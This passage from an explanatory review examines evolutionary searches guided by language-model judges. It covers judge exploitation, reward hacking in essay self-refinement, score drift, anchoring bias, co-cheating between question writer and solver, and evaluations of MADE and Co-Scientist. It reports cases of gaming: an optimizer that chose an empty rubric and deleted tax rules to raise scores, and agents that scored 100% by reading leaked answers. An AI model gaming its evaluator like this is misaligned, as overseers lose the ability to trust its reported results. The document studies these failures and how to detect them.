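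Early in a search, when the candidates have obvious faults, as Hu and Tang's one-sentence instructions did, real improvements can be the easier way to raise a score. Essays show a similar pattern. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had the same model both judge and rewrite 23 college application essays, five times each. Three people rated each version on the same ten-point scales as the judge.

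With GPT-3.5, the judge's overall ratings of the revised essays were well above the human ratings, and human raters considered the last revision worse. Human ratings for depth, detail and style leveled off after one revision or later fell. Grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the human raters. The model corrects grammar well and the judge can recognize the corrections, so real improvements could still raise the score. GPT-4's ratings were also too high, but the human ratings of its later revisions rose as well.

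The judge's error in this experiment came partly from the conversation. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only the finished essay gave ratings close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's ratings and the human ratings was not statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. A judge that reads each candidate in isolation avoids this problem. Each revision replaced the last, so the experiment had no selection step, but the author saw the judge's comments and could write to satisfy them.

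*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small numerical example of a search whose results first improve and then get worse. In the example, a model can produce five outputs.

| Output | How often the model writes it | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

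The judge ranks the three common outputs correctly but overrates the two rare ones. Suppose the search draws *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If *F*(*i*) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than output *i*, the search ends with output *i* with probability

*F*(*i*)ⁿ − *F*(*i* − 1)ⁿ,

where *i* − 1 is the output with the next lower score. The averages are then as follows.

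| Outputs drawn | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Eight draws probably include the excellent output c but not the worst exploit, e. Among 1,000 draws, e is almost certain to appear, and it always gets the highest score when it does. The score rises throughout, so nobody could find the best stopping point by watching it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point at which further optimization starts to reduce true quality the hacking threshold.

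A judge that overrates what the proposer already tends to write can mislead the search from the first generation, before it makes any real gains. Wahi also considers a judge that gives 0.90 to output a, the worthless one that the model writes half the time, and scores the others almost correctly. Drawing just two outputs and keeping the one this judge scores higher lowers the average quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

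These calculations use independent draws. An evolutionary search breeds from its winners, so it could reach a rare exploit much sooner if the intermediate steps also score well, as eighteen hours of hot tea did on the way to three days.

### Judges that survive more search

Some imperfect judges have no hacking threshold. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyzed a search that draws more and more candidates and keeps the one the judge scores highest. They assumed that true quality has an upper limit and that the judge's error does not depend on true quality. Whether a threshold exists then depends on how often very large errors occur.

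- If the errors follow a normal distribution, drawing more candidates never reduces average quality. Huge errors are so rare that a very high score still points to a good candidate.
- If huge errors are more common, as in distributions with heavy tails, the very highest scores come mostly from error. The winner's average quality eventually falls back to that of a random pick.

Search does worse if the judge is least reliable on bad candidates. Their scores then vary the most, so one of them tends to get the highest score. Even normally distributed errors can then make the winner worse than a random pick. This may be a realistic concern for creative text, where a judge may have seen few examples of odd, bad candidates, though the analysis does not test that.

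On real data, the problem was uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models (networks trained to score answers) on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions were in programming. In the worst one, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

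So an ordinary pool of 32 answers seldom contains enough exploits to make selection harmful. But the answers in these pools were all first attempts. A search that bred new answers from ones the scoring model overrated would fill the top of the pool with more overrated answers.

### Stories with nearly perfect scores

People rated some of the results of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the early search for opinion pieces, stories and poems. The proposer usually started from three examples written by hand. For opinions and most of the story experiments, the search divided a scale, such as romance to horror, into 20 sections and treated each section as a type of text. Quality scores ran from 0 to 1.

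Six readers rated 140 finished texts on a five-point scale, taking into account flow, plot, repetition and relevance. Two readers rated each text without knowing which method had produced it. The readers were co-authors and colleagues of the researchers, which is a weakness even in a blind test. The two ratings of each text differed by 0.9 points on average.

Human and AI judgments agreed fairly well overall. The model and a reader assigned a text to the same category, such as romance, horror or neither, 73% of the time, and two readers agreed equally often. When both readers chose the same category, the model agreed with them 82% of the time. Readers' quality ratings also tended to rise with the model's quality score.

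That relationship disappeared among texts with scores between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspected that the search had found phrasings that raised the score without improving the text. The judge could also be too imprecise at this scale, since score differences below 0.005 may be meaningless even for texts that were not optimized against it. The study did not distinguish between these explanations.

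Two of its other results look more like exploitation. When the search began with texts that the model had written without examples, it reached roughly comparable AI scores, but the readers' average rating was 2.2 instead of 3.9. The handwritten examples had probably kept the search near texts that people like, which the score alone did not do.

In the other result, a cruder measure replaced the judge: the similarity between a text and a sentence describing what the researchers wanted. The highest-scoring texts came to resemble that sentence, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". Readers gave these texts an average of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for the matching search with a language model as judge. Each average covers only five texts, but the exploit is easy to see. The language model was evidently harder to exploit than the similarity measure.

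Later evidence on stories is less encouraging about AI judges in general. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares human and AI ratings of human-written stories on 11 subjective qualities. Only elaboration had a rank correlation above 0.30, and the correlation for surprise was 0.01. No search had optimized these stories, so exploitation did not cause the disagreement. But if a search used such a judge to select for surprise, the scores would carry almost no information about what people find surprising, and any consistent bias in them would steer the search. None of these studies had people rate stories evolved over many generations with a recent model as the judge.

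### Scores with an accidental cause

Selection compares scores regardless of what produced them, so faults outside the judge can misdirect the search as readily as the judge's own errors. Two of the failures in Wahi's catalogue began with such faults.

In an early version of the software-rating project, a model rewrote the judge's instructions, and the search kept the version that produced ratings closest to the reference. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose with no ratings, so the program that read its answers silently entered a 3 for every quality.

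Always giving a score of 3 can produce a lower average error than using a real judge. If people rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, the constant score is wrong by 0.5 points on average, while a judge that rates them 4, 4, 2 and 5 is wrong by 1.25. In the actual case, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search chose the empty rubric. A person discovered the mistake afterwards.

The other fault was in the answer key. A program that imported human reviewers' decisions recorded a contract as acceptable whenever a certain piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. It therefore labeled one contract "compliant" even though the contract lacked its compulsory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's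 prompt, which raised the score but left the agent without those rules in every later contract review.

Leaked answers also raised scores. Agents that could find stored answers scored 100% on six suites, compared with 35% to 89% after Wahi removed their access to the answers.

A search can take more than the score into account. Wahi's later system lets fixed checks overrule the judge, and a person can read the winning candidate. Reading works best when the candidate is a prompt that states its trick openly. Most of the prompts that Biddulph and Carroll evolved did so once the trick was in frequent use. When a language model deleted those passages, scores fell and true quality rose, though the researchers had told it which trick to look for. A reader who knows the bottle can just as easily catch a description that promises three days of hot tea, but a slight preference for certain words is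 much harder to spot.

Many searches may have none of these failures. On Wahi's largest suite, one round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. However, the held-out gain is two cases, and the same language-model judge scored both groups.

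## How the meaning of a score drifts during a search

A search often compares a candidate's stored score with the score of a much newer candidate. That comparison is unreliable if scores drift, meaning that the same score no longer indicates the same quality. Drift can happen in three ways.

- The judge changes. Its developer updates the model, or the judge sees a growing record of earlier verdicts, and the same text then gets a different score.
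- The candidates move. The judge stays the same, but the search produces texts unlike those on which the developer checked it against human ratings.
- The proposer and the judge come to share errors. They agree more and more often without being right more often.

Two papers use the phrase "judge drift" differently. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses it for a judge that changes. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a fixed judge that comes to agree less with human evaluators because the cases it evaluates have changed.

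### When the judge changes

Many searches call their judge over the internet by a model name, and the developer can change which model that name refers to. For example, deepseek-chat referred to DeepSeek V4 Flash when *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) used it to study judges, and it may refer to another model later.

Li used about 1,500 chatbot answers and 1,500 summaries to measure how far scores can shift. Switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark strictly lowered the overall score of the summaries by 0.23.

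If the shop's judge became 0.7 points more lenient in generation twenty, new descriptions could replace better ones that kept their old scores. If it became 2.3 points stricter, hardly any new description could outscore the current best. A search can avoid both problems by re-scoring the survivors with the new candidates in every generation, though this requires extra calls to the judge.

A judge can also change without an update if it evaluates many items in one conversation. Temkit asked twelve models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. Some questions opened a fresh conversation, and others followed 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". On average, the earlier answers shifted verdicts about five percentage points toward the more common answer. The effect was about twice as strong on items that a model had answered inconsistently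 in fresh conversations, so close candidates are probably affected most.

Five earlier answers had as much influence as fifty. A search that judged all its candidates in one conversation would therefore pick up this bias almost at once rather than over generations. The effect is small, and Temkit could not classify about 7% of the replies as "yes" or "no". If all of those replies had gone against the effect, it would almost disappear.

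Earlier scores can shift a judge's scoring more. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a note that the text was a revision, with the attempt number and an earlier score. They drew these scores at random from below 4, the passing mark, so the scores carried no information about the text.

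With the note, average scores fell for seven of the eight judges. They fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but showed no clear change for Llama 3.1 8B. When GPT-4.1 was tested further on one piece of creative writing, it hardly mattered whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the score from that of the rest of the note.

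Warning the judge to ignore the note had mixed results. The score GPT-4.1 gave one summary still fell by 0.46 points with the warning, compared with 0.43 without it. In another test, GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three classes, and a note with a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy by an average of 7.8 percentage points. The warning eliminated this average loss.

In a search, such a note would put offspring at a disadvantage against first-generation candidates, which have no earlier score. Judging every candidate in a new conversation, with no record of its ancestors, avoids both this problem and the one Temkit found.

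### Five rounds of essay revision

In their 2024 essay experiment, where the in-loop scores rose above the human ones, Pan and colleagues also tested the effect of a shared conversation. One model played both author and judge, and each role saw either one or three previous rounds, which gave four arrangements. They ran each arrangement on 23 essays with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, producing 92 revision sequences per model.

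The human ratings came from 23 freelancers, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities. They first had to pass a trial on essays of known quality. No rater saw two versions from the same line of revision, so none could reward an essay for improving on its previous draft.

With GPT-3.5, the gap between the in-loop and human scores depended on the arrangement.

| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap |
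|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, since a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 largely agreed with the human raters. Pan and colleagues never paired two different models, so it is unclear whether the gap requires a shared model. With only 23 essays in each arrangement, they could also have missed a modest gap.

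In one of the printed GPT-3.5 examples, the scores followed the text only loosely. The judge gave a student's story about leading a school speaking team 5 out of 10 for detail. The first rewrite kept the same events and mostly swapped phrases, but it scored 8. The second added two sentences about leadership at the end and scored 9. The author then returned that version unchanged, and the judge gave it a 7. Randomness in the model's output may explain the drop, but a search that kept the highest score would have recorded the 9.

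GPT-4's smaller gap suggests that stronger models are less prone to this, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The experiment also followed single lines of revision, not a population of candidates. A search that can return to an earlier version might avoid some of the decline, or it might keep the versions that the judge overrated most.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with recent models. The closest evidence is *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which compares first and second attempts at the same task. On a subjective film-rating task, every model did worse on its second attempt, by 5% to 29%, while people improved by about 18%. On more objective tasks, the models' results changed little. Further tests with GPT-5 models showed the same pattern. The comparison doesn't involve a judge's scores, so it supports only the finding that further revision can stop helping.

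### When the candidates move

A judge that never changes can still become less accurate as the search produces different kinds of candidates. The shop might test its judge on ordinary first drafts and find that it agrees well with shoppers. Thirty generations later, the candidates might all be short and full of jokes, a style that was rare in the drafts used for the test.

Kleinkop and colleagues created such a change on purpose. They used 600 online-shopping conversations in German and English, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The judge scored 500 chatbot turns in sequence. At set points, an optimizer revised the judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to the human ratings of the turns so far. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high-rated and low-rated turns.

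The table gives the judge's median error, in points on the five-point scale, for streams in which the low-rated turns came first. The optimizers either rewrote the rubric or chose rated examples to include in the prompt, and one combined such examples with prompts evolved by GEPA.

| Judge and revision method | Before the change | Just after | After the next revision | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
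| GPT-5.4 nano, new rubric | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GEPA and examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4, new rubric | 0.34 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, examples | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The rewritten rubrics had the lowest errors before the change and the highest just after it. The reported improvements imply that GPT-5.4 nano's error with its original prompt fell from roughly 0.85 to 0.6 at the same point, so the later turns were not simply harder to judge. Its new rubric went from much better than the original prompt to slightly worse, probably because it had become too specialized to the earlier turns, though the experiment does not prove this. A shop that tuned its judge closely on first-generation descriptions would run a similar risk.

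With further revisions, all twelve tested combinations of judge and method were again better than the original prompt by the end of the streams, although most had a smaller advantage than before the change. Revising sooner also helped. When the optimizer ran as soon as the average error over the latest 20 turns reached 0.4, GPT-5.4 nano's error over the whole stream was 0.47 with new rubrics, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule.

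That rule requires an immediate human rating for every turn. The researchers already had these ratings stored, but a shop would have to collect them. Revising the prompt also changes the judge, so the search must then re-score any older candidates it keeps.

The researchers chose how the stream changed in this experiment, but in a search, selection moves the candidates toward whatever the judge scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows this effect in training. A frozen judge accepted 65% of a model's wrong answers at first and 89% after the model had trained on such verdicts.

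### Re-scoring the same texts

If people agree less with the judge as a search proceeds, either the judge or the candidates may have changed. A developer can find out which by setting aside some texts before the search starts and having the judge re-score them in every generation. These texts stay the same, so a lasting shift in their scores means the judge has changed. If their scores hold steady while people agree less with the judge about new candidates, the candidates have changed.

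Suppose the shop sets aside 25 descriptions. Every ten generations, it also asks shoppers to rate the newest candidates. The last column gives the share of pairs of these candidates for which the judge and the shoppers prefer the same text.

| Generation | Judge on fixed texts | Judge on new candidates | Shoppers on new candidates | Same preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 75% |
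| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 74% |
| 20 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 73% |
| 30 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 56% |

Between generations 10 and 20, the fixed texts gain 0.6 points, so the judge has become more lenient. It still ranks new candidates about as well as before, so the shop only needs to re-score the older ones. Between generations 20 and 30, the fixed texts stay at 6.6, but the judge's average on new candidates rises while the shoppers' average falls. The judge and the shoppers agree on only 56% of pairs, close to chance. Re-scoring can't fix this, because the judge hasn't changed and its scores no longer identify the better candidates.

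The shop can also estimate how much each change contributed. If *J* is the change in the average score of the fixed texts since the start, and *G* is the judge's average on new candidates minus the shoppers' average, then

contribution of the moving candidates = (*G* now − *G* at the start) − *J*.

By generation 30, *G* has grown from 0.1 to 1.7, a rise of 1.6 points. The change in the judge accounts for 0.6 points and the change in the candidates for the other 1.0. This split assumes that the judge's change affects old and new texts equally. If the earlier version of the judge is still available, the shop can check this assumption by having it score the new candidates too.

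The more fixed texts the shop uses, the smaller the shift it can detect. If the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of one point, the average change over 25 texts has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2 points. The shop could then detect a shift of 0.6 points but could not distinguish a shift of 0.2 from chance.

Li tested a version of this check on streams of 1,200 evaluations, using texts that people had already rated. When the judge re-scored one of 50 fixed texts after every 20 evaluations, the check detected the switch between the two Gemini models in only 4 of 60 runs. With 200 fixed texts and one re-scored after every five evaluations, it detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. For the chatbot answers, the median delay was 498 evaluations, or about 100 re-scored texts. A search could probably detect a switch sooner by re-scoring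 the whole set at once and comparing each text's new score with its earlier one.

Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, thirty independent checks have a 79% chance of at least one. In Li's tests on chatbot answers, repeating an ordinary significance test after every observation gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Li's method, which accumulates evidence through a series of bets much as PACE does when it compares candidates, gave a false alarm in 3% of those streams.

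An average score can hide a change that raises some texts' scores and lowers others. When Li switched Gemini models, the average score for correctness moved by less than 0.01, but the two judges gave the same score to only 70% of the answers. Such a change can alter which candidate wins, so the shop should also compare the scores for each fixed text.

Comparing a judge's new scores for the fixed texts with its old ones is enough to show that the judge has changed, but human ratings of those texts are needed to tell whether it has become better or worse. Those ratings can also go out of date. If shoppers tire of jokes, a judge that matches last year's ratings perfectly will still pick the wrong descriptions.

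### When two models learn the same mistakes

Two models can agree more over time because they are learning the right answers or the same wrong ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that model judges can come to agree with each other while moving away from human judgment. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in models that write and answer their own training questions.

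They studied Dr. Zero, a system for training agents that search for information before they answer. One model reads a document and writes a question with an answer. Another, the solver, attempts the question five times. The accepted questions train the solver, which learns to give the supplied answers. The question writer earns a reward that depends on the number of matching attempts, *k*:

reward = (5 − *k*)/4 for *k* = 1, 2, 3 or 4, and 0 for *k* = 0 or 5.

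The question writer earns the highest reward when the solver seems to get a question right once in five attempts, which favors hard but solvable questions. But the system never checks whether the supplied answer is correct. If a document says a bridge opened in 1932 and the question writer misreads the year as 1923, the solver trains on the wrong year. When a later question draws on the same document, the solver may repeat the error, and the match earns the question writer a reward. Chen and colleagues call this co-cheating, though it involves no intention to cheat.

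They ran three rounds of training with the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. Afterwards, GPT-6 Astra compared the saved questions and answers with the source documents. In the first round, the solver and the question writer gave the same wrong answer in only 0.4% of attempts with the smaller model and 0.3% with the larger one. The table shows the third round.

| Share of attempts | 4B model | 9B model |
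|---|---|---|
| Solver matches the supplied answer | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Solver is correct | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Solver is correct, supplied answer is wrong | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The training system has access only to the first row. That figure overstates the solver's true accuracy by 4.1 points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger, which is the third row minus the fourth. Errors that the models share raise the figure, while errors they don't share lower it because the solver loses credit for correct answers.

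Chen and colleagues tried checking each supplied answer before training on it, but this reduced false agreement only slightly, to 5.7% and 7.2%, and nearly doubled the computation. They asked the same model each question three more times with the document and three times without it. They accepted a question only if the majority answers from both sets agreed, and trained on that answer.

A majority vote can reinforce a consistent mistake. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, the majority of three attempts will be that answer about 90% of the time. Extra attempts also don't correct a solver that has already trained on wrong answers from the same document.

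CrossFit, the researchers' main remedy, addresses that problem by splitting the source documents into two groups and training an extra solver on each. Questions from one group go to the extra solver trained on the other, and that solver's answers determine the question writer's reward. The question writer then can't earn a reward for an error from a document just because the solver learned it from the same document. The main solver still trains on all the accepted questions.

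| Method | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B | Benchmark score, 4B | Benchmark score, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-training | | | 38.4% | 40.9% |
| Standard training | 6.1% | 8.8% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| Six extra answers | 5.7% | 7.2% | 40.7% | 43.6% |
| CrossFit | 3.0% | 3.7% | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Six extra answers and CrossFit | 2.0% | 1.7% | 49.1% | 51.5% |

The benchmark score is the average over seven sets of questions with known answers. Standard training raised it by less than 2 points, while CrossFit raised it by about 10.

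A further test on 3,000 saved questions measured the effect of the split alone. False agreement stayed at 6.4% and 8.7% with an extra solver trained on the same documents as the questions, so using a separate model did not help by itself. Splitting individual questions at random gave 5.0% and 6.2%, because questions from one document could land in both groups. Splitting by document gave 0.4% and 0.1%.

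These results depend on the verdicts of another language model, which left about 14% of cases unresolved. CrossFit also can't remove errors that the models learned before this training began, or errors that appear in documents from both groups.

This is training, which changes the models themselves. An evolutionary search usually leaves its proposer and judge unchanged, so they may share errors from the start but don't learn new ones from each other. A similar loop could form if a developer trained the judge on the winners of earlier searches, or put those winners in its prompt as examples of good work. By analogy with CrossFit, keeping a product's own past winners out of the examples might then help, but this is untested. Re-scoring fixed texts could miss the problem if the judge's new errors affected only texts that resemble recent winners.

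Labels do not always get worse when models train on their own output, and a decline can have other causes. In *AERO* (2026), answers chosen by majority vote were right only 35% of the time by the fifth round of training, which the paper attributes to harder questions. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the accuracy of a model's own mathematics labels rose over three rounds. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge together with the model that writes the tasks and the solver that answers them. The system labeled the solver's answer as the better one in each comparison, and an independent evaluator agreed with that label more than 60% of the time in every round. The judge also improved on an outside benchmark.

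## Checking the winner with an evaluator the search never used

A developer who doubts the winner's score can retest the winner on the items from the search or on new ones. The retest can use the same judge or an independent evaluator, meaning a judge, human panel or experiment whose verdicts the search never used. Each combination can reveal different faults.

| | Same judge | Independent evaluator |
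|---|---|---|
| Items from the search | Scores that were high by chance in one reading; changes in the judge | The judge's biases, including self-preference and exploitation |
| New items | Luck in the choice of items | Luck and bias, except for errors that both evaluators share |

Suppose the shop's evolved prompt scored 1.5 points above the starting prompt during the search, but only 0.4 points of that is a real improvement across the catalogue. Another 0.5 comes from fitting the products in the selection set, 0.4 from the judge's bias toward descriptions that open with a question, and 0.2 from chance variation in the judge's scores.

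| Test | Measured gain |
|---|---|
| In-loop scores | 1.5 |
| Same products, same judge | 1.3 |
| New products, same judge | 0.8 |
| Same products, shoppers | 0.9 |
| New products, shoppers | 0.4 |

Scoring descriptions of new products with the old judge removes nearly half the apparent gain, but half of what remains is the judge's bias. Asking shoppers about the old products removes the bias but leaves the gain from luck, because the prompt does write better descriptions of those products. These figures assume that the judge's bias is the same on old and new products. But a search can also exploit an error the judge makes about one particular product, in which case testing on new products would remove part of the bias too.

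The independent evaluator should score both the starting prompt and the winner, without knowing which is which. Shoppers, for example, may give a 6 to texts that the AI judge gives an 8, so only the gains they measure from the starting prompt to the winner are comparable.

### A search that needs no exact test

MADE, the judge-guided search that Zhao and colleagues describe, is a useful case because its reported gains are large. It works in four steps.

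1. A model splits the user's request into separate yes-or-no requirements. For a chart, these might be whether it is a scatter plot and whether it has a title.
2. A second model, the creator, writes four candidates.
3. A judge marks each requirement 1 if the candidate meets it and 0 if not, and writes comments on what to fix. With *k* requirements and marks *v*₁ to *v_k*, the candidate's fitness is (*v*₁ + … + *v_k*)/*k*.
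4. The search copies the best candidate into the next generation unchanged. The top two become parents, and the creator repairs them using the judge's comments.

Steps 3 and 4 run for three rounds. In the experiments, GPT-4.1 nano was the creator and GPT-4o the judge.

There are good reasons to split the request into separate requirements. A judge asked whether a chart is good has to decide each time what "good" means, but it can tell whether the chart has a title by looking. Averaging over several requirements also reduces the effect of independent errors. The creator can use the judge's comments to see what to repair, and when Zhao and colleagues passed on only the numerical score, the result on a chart-drawing benchmark fell from 59.9 to 54.3 out of 100. A person can also check a list of yes-or-no verdicts much more easily than a single 7 out of 10.

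Zhao and colleagues tested the judge's stability by scoring the same charts repeatedly. Differences between charts, rather than between repeat readings, accounted for 90% of the variation in scores when they increased the randomness of the judge's output, and 93% when they added noise to the images. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still make the same mistake every time, such as overlooking mislabelled axes. This percentage also rises when the charts vary widely in quality, much as overall correlation did for Landesberg's judge, so it is weak evidence of how well the judge chooses among similar charts.

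### Who graded the results

MADE did better than its comparison on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Comparison | MADE | Final grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI: software requirements met | 39.9% | 61.9% | Not stated |
| InfoBench, hard set: answers that meet every requirement | 72% | 95% | Not stated |
| BigGen: reasoning, planning and other abilities, from 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 | MADE's judge |
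| MatPlotBench: charts, from 0 to 100 | 46.2 | 59.9 | MADE's judge |

The reported scores for BigGen and MatPlotBench come from the same judge that guided the search, on the same tasks, so the winner's curse makes some increase almost automatic. The MatPlotBench scores are partly grounded in outside evidence because the judge compared each chart with a reference image, but no independent evaluator confirmed them.

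DevAI consists of 55 software projects with 365 requirements. The 39.9% is the score of GPT-Pilot, another developer's coding system. MADE's best first drafts already met 48.5%, so the three rounds of evolution account for 13.4 of the 22 points between the two systems. Over the same rounds, the share of projects that met all their requirements fell from 3.6% to 1.8%, or from two projects to one. GPT-Pilot completed three. A difference of one project could easily be chance, but it shows how the average can rise without producing more finished software, since a program that meets six of seven requirements scores 0.86 even if the unmet requirement is that it runs.

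In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), the study that introduced DevAI, three experts graded GPT-Pilot's work and agreed that it met about 29% of the requirements. The 39.9% in the MADE comparison must therefore come from different runs or a more lenient grader. If the grader was a language model, its type matters. A survey, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), reports that an ordinary judge agrees with people on these projects 60% to 70% of the time, and one that works as an agent about 90% of the time. According to the survey, the experts' grading took 86.5 hours and cost about $1,300. That covered three coding systems, so a similar check of MADE's first drafts and final programs would probably have been affordable.

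InfoBench has 500 instructions and 2,250 yes-or-no questions about whether an answer follows them. The original study, *InFoBench* (2024), and *TOWER* (2024), which reuses its data, both have a language model answer the questions. If Zhao and colleagues did the same with GPT-4o, the final grade would be very close to the fitness signal. The jump from 72% to 95% also looks larger than the change behind it, a rise from 92% to 99% in the average share of requirements met. If each instruction had 4.5 independent requirements, the benchmark's average, we would expect 69% of answers to pass all of them at the lower rate (0.92^4.5) and 96% at the higher one. The comparison also sets one direct answer against the best of several attempts.

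These high starting scores also make it harder to distinguish good candidates. An answer judged on five requirements can only score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Once several candidates meet all five, they tie at 1 and the search can't rank them, even if one reads much better. Splitting a request into requirements is most useful when its important qualities fit on a checklist. A description of a bottle can state the capacity, mention the steel and stay under sixty words but still be unpersuasive.

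### Ratings from simulated debates

Research ideas are harder to check than charts. Co-Scientist, the Google system that Gottweis and colleagues describe, ranks its hypotheses by Elo rating, starting each new one at 1200. When two highly ranked hypotheses are matched, Gemini simulates a scientific debate over several turns and then picks the better one. Matches between lower-ranked hypotheses use a single comparison instead of a debate. The system favors matches between similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and highly ranked ones. Another agent then combines, simplifies or extends the leaders to write new hypotheses, which also compete.

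If a hypothesis wins a share *p* of its matches against rivals with equal ratings, it settles above them by about

400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points.

A hypothesis that wins 90% of its matches against rivals rated 1200 ends up near 1580. If the same hypothesis faced equally good rivals, it would win half its matches and stay at 1200. Each match moves points from the loser to the winner, so the pool's average stays at 1200 however good or bad its hypotheses are.

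Gottweis and colleagues tracked ratings over 203 research goals and found that hypotheses from later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones. Old and new hypotheses compete in the same pool, so the judge did prefer the later ones. This doesn't show how much better they were, and the researchers note that the rating is not based on independent ground truth. They also saw no sign that the improvement was levelling off, but a search that was exploiting its judge could produce the same curve.

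On 15 of these goals, Co-Scientist's hypotheses also overtook human experts' best guesses in the ratings. Gemini both judged the matches and wrote Co-Scientist's entries, so self-preference may have contributed.

Even within one pool, the size of a lead is less reliable than the order. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) compares chatbots' Elo ratings from language-model verdicts with those from human votes. The judges often put the chatbots in the right order, but their ratings were off by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. An error of 63 points makes two equal chatbots look as if one would beat the other 59% of the time. Such errors do little harm when a search only needs to pick parents, but they matter when a developer reports a gain in Elo points.

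### Co-Scientist against answers, experts and experiments

Gottweis and colleagues also checked the tournament ratings against known answers. They gave Co-Scientist questions from GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, even among answers to the same question. The top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of questions. So the tournament can pick out correct answers, at least for questions that have a settled answer.

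Open research questions appear to be much harder. The researchers built a second test from 200 recent biology papers, in which the system had to rediscover a paper's hypothesis without access to it. One of Co-Scientist's agents reviews hypotheses for correctness. In its standard reviews, a correct hypothesis had a 52% chance of scoring higher than an incorrect one, where guessing gives 50%. The chance rose to 60% when the agent also received a summary of problems found in earlier reviews. On GPQA, it had been 63% with standard reviews. These results use review scores, not Elo ratings, but they suggest that success on exam questions overstates how well such a judge can assess new ideas.

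The experts favored Co-Scientist only slightly. Those who had written 11 of the research goals ranked outputs from Co-Scientist and three ordinary models without knowing which system had produced which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would average 2.5, and with 11 goals a difference of 0.14 is well within chance. Four language models, two of them Gemini models, also ranked the outputs for 15 goals, and all four put Co-Scientist first. Because the experts barely preferred Co-Scientist, their agreement with the models is less reassuring than it sounds.

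In a separate review, oncologists gave mostly high marks to 78 of Co-Scientist's proposals for using existing drugs against cancer. Another clinician had already removed the implausible proposals, so the marks apply only to Co-Scientist's filtered output.

The laboratory experiments are the most independent evidence. Experts selected five drugs from 30 top-ranked candidates for treating acute myeloid leukemia to test on cancer cells. Three inhibited the cells, and two had little or no effect. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer, and experts chose three for testing. Only one, KIRA6, worked. It was 18 times as potent against one leukemia cell line as against non-cancerous control cells, but it was less potent against two other leukemia lines than against the control cells. In a study of liver scarring, drugs aimed at two of three proposed targets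 reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue.

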